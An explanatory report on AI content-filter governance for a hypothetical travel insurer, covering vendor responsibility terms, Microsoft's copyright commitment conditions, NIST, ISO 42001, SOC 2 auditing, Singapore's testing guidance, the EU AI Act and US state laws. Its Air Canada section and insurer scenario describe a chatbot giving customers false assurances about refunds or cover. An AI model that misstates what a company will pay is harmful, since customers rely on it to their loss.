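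### Duties that vendors leave with the customer

Cloud companies divide responsibility with their customers. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS secures the data centres and the services that run in them, and the customer is responsible for how it configures and uses those services. AWS's service terms make customers responsible for decisions and advice based on AWS's AI services. When Google Cloud's Model Armor only returns a verdict on a message, the customer's application has to do any blocking.

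Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* makes customers responsible for ensuring that applications built on its OpenAI service follow the company's code of conduct. It also recommends measuring harms again after adding a filter to check whether it works.

This division is partly reasonable, because Microsoft doesn't know what the insurer's policies cover. But the vendor trains the classifier and may not publish its error rates, so the customer takes responsibility for a tool it can't fully inspect. Before signing, the insurer could ask for error rates and advance notice of model changes, though a travel insurer probably has less bargaining power than a large bank.

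### A copyright promise that depends on settings

Using a product's built-in filters can be a condition of legal protection from its vendor. If someone sues a business customer for copyright infringement over the output of Microsoft's Copilots or its Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer used the guardrails and content filters built into the product (Microsoft, 2024).

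Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions for Azure OpenAI, where customers can change the safety settings. The last column is based on the default settings in February 2025.

| Condition | Which applications | Do the defaults meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A standing instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement | All | No |
| A report on tests designed to detect copied content, which the customer keeps and gives to Microsoft if there is a claim | All | No |
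| The copyrighted-text filter is on and blocks | Open-ended writing | Yes |
| The copyrighted-code filter is on and blocks or labels | Code generation | Yes |
| The filter for users' prompt attacks is on and blocks | Open-ended writing and code generation | Yes |

An insurer with every default filter on could therefore still have no cover, because the default settings don't include the required instruction or tests. Its 500 questions were about insurance, so they probably wouldn't count as tests for copied content. The three filter conditions may not apply to its assistant, since Microsoft lists extra requirements only for open-ended writing and code.

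Suppose the insurer's marketing team uses the same service for open-ended writing, such as travel articles. The prompt attack filter keeps blocking harmless drafts, so an engineer changes it from blocking to labelling. In February 2025, customers could turn this filter off without Microsoft's approval. The drafts now get through, but the insurer has given up Microsoft's legal defence for that application, and its lawyers may not find out until somebody sues.

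Some applications show text to the user before the filter has finished checking it, and the commitment doesn't cover any of that text the filter later flags as copied. Microsoft can also add conditions, usually with six months' notice on the same web page, so someone at the insurer has to keep checking that page. As the customer, the insurer must demonstrate that it met the conditions, so it needs dated records of its settings.

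Directions on Microsoft (2023) quotes an analyst, Cherry, who thought Microsoft might avoid keeping its promise by relying on another condition, which bars customers from giving a Copilot material they have no right to use. This condition is much harder to check than the filter conditions because people often can't tell whether they have that right, especially where exceptions such as fair use might apply.

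The commitment covers only intellectual property claims. If the assistant wrongly promises to pay for the injured man's surgery, the commitment does not protect the insurer, even if every setting is correct.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two widely used frameworks cover a much broader range of risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four parts are Govern (assigning responsibility), Map (working out who could suffer harm and how), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results). A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", or confidently stated falsehoods, which would include the promise to pay for surgery.

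ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. The table compares some provisions of the two frameworks with what the insurer could find in a filter log.

| Requirement | What the log contains | What the insurer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A documented risk tolerance (NIST) | The threshold and the number of blocked messages | The error rates it accepts, and its reasons |
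| Evidence that the system is valid and reliable for its intended use (NIST) | Messages the filter flagged | Labelled samples that reveal misses and false promises |
| A way for users to report problems and appeal (NIST) | The blocked message | A complaints process, and the outcomes |
| Internal audits and reviews by senior management (ISO) | Data for the reviewers | An audit by someone who doesn't run the filter, and the managers' decisions |
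| Correction of failures and their causes (ISO) | Repeated errors, if somebody looks for them | The cause, the remedy, and a later check that it worked |

An ISO certificate covers a management system within a stated scope, so the vendor's certificate doesn't cover the insurer's assistant. Even the insurer's own certificate wouldn't show how many harmful messages its filter misses, because neither framework sets a maximum error rate. An insurer could set a high error limit, document its reasons and keep a fairly poor filter.

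### A control that exists and a control that works

Suppose an auditor visits the insurer on 1 March, finds the violence filter set to Medium, sends a test message and watches the filter block it. The filter existed and worked that day, but it may not have worked on 20 February.

Auditors distinguish between a control's design, meaning whether it would prevent the problem if it worked as intended, and its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it did work throughout a period. SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies commission on their own controls, therefore come in two types. A Type 1 report covers design on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period, often six or twelve months.

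| What the auditor wants to know about the filter | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would it catch the harms that matter? | Test results on labelled messages at the chosen threshold | The live website uses a different setting |
| Was it on and working on 1 March? | The settings, and a blocked test message | Somebody changes the filter on 2 March |
| Did it work from January to June? | Dated test messages from the whole period, with their results | A fault between tests, or one that affects other kinds of message |

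An auditor who checked only the settings during the Microsoft 365 Copilot fault would have found nothing wrong, which shows why the period matters. If such a fault lasts 30 days, a company that tests the rule every three months has about a one in three chance of testing during the fault, and will find it only if the test email is in an affected folder. A weekly test of the affected folders would find it within seven days.

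Auditors often test an automated control only once, then look for evidence that nobody has changed the program. This works for ordinary software, which treats the same input the same way every time. It is less reliable for a vendor's content filter, because the vendor can change the filter without the customer doing anything. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters automatically. An insurer using such a filter could have an empty change log for a year in which the filter's behaviour changed twice.

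The staff who respond to flags are part of the control too. At about 1,275 blocked messages a month, the insurer would have about 7,650 to review in six months. An auditor could draw 60 at random and check whether somebody read each one by the insurer's deadline. If all 60 were read on time, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that staff missed the deadline for less than about 5% of the messages, or roughly 380. That miss rate may be acceptable for maths questions but not for messages about suicide, which the auditor should sample separately.

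Cloud vendors also commission SOC 2 reports, and the insurer should read the list of controls that the auditor assumes customers will run themselves. These might include deciding who holds access keys and removing the accounts of people who leave. If the insurer hasn't put these controls in place, a clean report on the vendor gives it much less assurance.

### Singapore's guidance on testing applications

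Singapore's government has published unusually specific advice on testing the finished application instead of only the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The Foundation ran the pilot because most testing focused on models, even though connecting a model to an organisation's data and systems adds more ways to fail.

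The country's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), then drew on the pilot for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The guidance is voluntary. It recommends testing the whole application first, then its parts, for example by running the application with and without its filter. That comparison would have shown how much the filter contributed to the 0% attack success rate in the Microsoft Tech Community test.

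IMDA accepts scores from AI judges as evidence, but only as a supplement to expert judgement, with people checking a sample. It wants organisations to set the pass mark before testing, and to change it later only if they have evidence for the change and document it.

A high score isn't enough on its own. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy could still fail dangerously in the other 1%, so staff should read the failures. For illegal content and high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures on known test cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but even one failure on something like harmful specialist advice requires an investigation. On the insurer's 500 questions, a 95% pass mark would allow 25 unsafe answers. If one of them went to the suicidal traveller,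 the insurer would have to investigate even if the other 499 answers were safe.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. Even if none of the prompts produces a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6% with 50 independent prompts, or 1.5% with 200. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA gives. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.

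The guidance's advice that deployers write their own tests is better supported. One of its examples is CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams and false claims on WhatsApp. Advai, a British testing firm, tested it with prompts that included 400 from two public collections and 386 that people wrote for the service. IMDA reports that the prompts written for CheckMate were essential for finding weaknesses specific to it.

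IMDA recommends much the same retests after launch as the insurer's own test plan, plus new tests when user feedback reveals a gap. IMDA says its guidance aligns particularly with the Measure part of NIST's framework and the ISO controls that cover a system's life cycle. An insurer that followed all of the guidance would have good test evidence, but would still have to decide who can switch the assistant off.

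### The EU AI Act in December 2026

In the European Union's AI Act, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Naming a junior employee who can't stop the system wouldn't be enough. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

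These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. It amended the articles on either side of Article 26 but did not change Article 26. The table gives the dates for the rules most relevant to a deployer.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Applies from |
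|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Already applies |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
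| Oversight, monitoring and logs for the high-risk uses listed in the Act | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not explaining a travel policy. If the insurer used AI to price health cover, it would have to follow Article 26 from December 2027.

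The insurer already has to make clear that its assistant is an AI system. It built the assistant and offers it under its own name, so it is probably the system's provider as well as its deployer, even though another company made the model. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't cover this duty. A content filter won't add the notice, so somebody has to put it on the website.

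The new bans are unusual because they make the quality of a filter legally important. A provider may not release a system without adequate safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make the banned images with it. The European Union lists guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards, but counts them as adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem. A provider that never tested its filter would struggle to show this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

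Companies still have little official detail about how to meet the high-risk rules. Authorities presume that a system meets the matching legal requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management for AI providers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the same presumption, though much of the work behind it would still be useful.

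### State laws for the largest developers

The main US state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) apply to the companies that develop these models, not to most businesses that use them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The insurer isn't covered, whatever its revenue, because it doesn't develop a frontier model.

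Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audits. According to another firm, Latham & Watkins, SB 315 requires a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

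These laws may help the insurer choose a vendor, since it can read the published frameworks. But the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so even a favourable audit wouldn't show whether an assistant built on the model answers questions about emergency surgery correctly.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can be liable for its assistant's answers even without a special AI law. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

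In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the argument that Air Canada wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. It also found no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

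This was a small claim, and the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A different court might give more weight to a clear warning beside the chat window. Still, the facts are very close to the insurer's problem. A harm filter would have passed the chatbot's answer, and the company's correct policy was one click away. If the assistant tells the injured man that the insurer will pay and he relies on this, the insurer's filter settings are unlikely to be much of a defence. Records showing that the insurer tested answers about cover and corrected the errors it found would be more relevant to whether it took reasonable care.

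### The paperwork objection

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus gave more time without fixing this. The European Union partly agrees. It acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and attributes this to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

Another concern besides cost is that an organisation can often complete the documents without making its system safer. The insurer could appoint an oversight officer who never opens the log, and write a policy that no one reads. Making compliance easier can make this worse. The Omnibus dropped the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff, so employers now only have to take measures to support it. That spares small firms some work, but a short video that nobody remembers might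 now be enough. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, for the assessments some deployers must make of a system's effects on people's rights. The tool will save time, but staff could use it to fill in the answers without thinking about them.

Lawmakers can require somebody independent to check the documents. Cooley (2026), another law firm, presents the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. That is better than asking developers to describe their own practices. But if the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass. The first audits aren't due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how strict they will be.

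Documents can also be useful when no outsider reads them. If the insurer writes down its pass mark before a test, a manager who wants to launch can't quietly lower it afterwards. Even the EU's requirement that safeguards demonstrably work means keeping records, since a provider needs test results to show that they do.

The most useful records are those that could reveal a failure. Weekly test results from the affected folders would have changed during the Copilot fault, but a signed statement that the filter was on would have looked the same as before. The travel agency with six employees could add a dated list of its monthly test messages and the assistant's replies to its one-page policy. It can probably do without any form that no law or contract requires and that staff would fill in the same way whether or not the filter worked.
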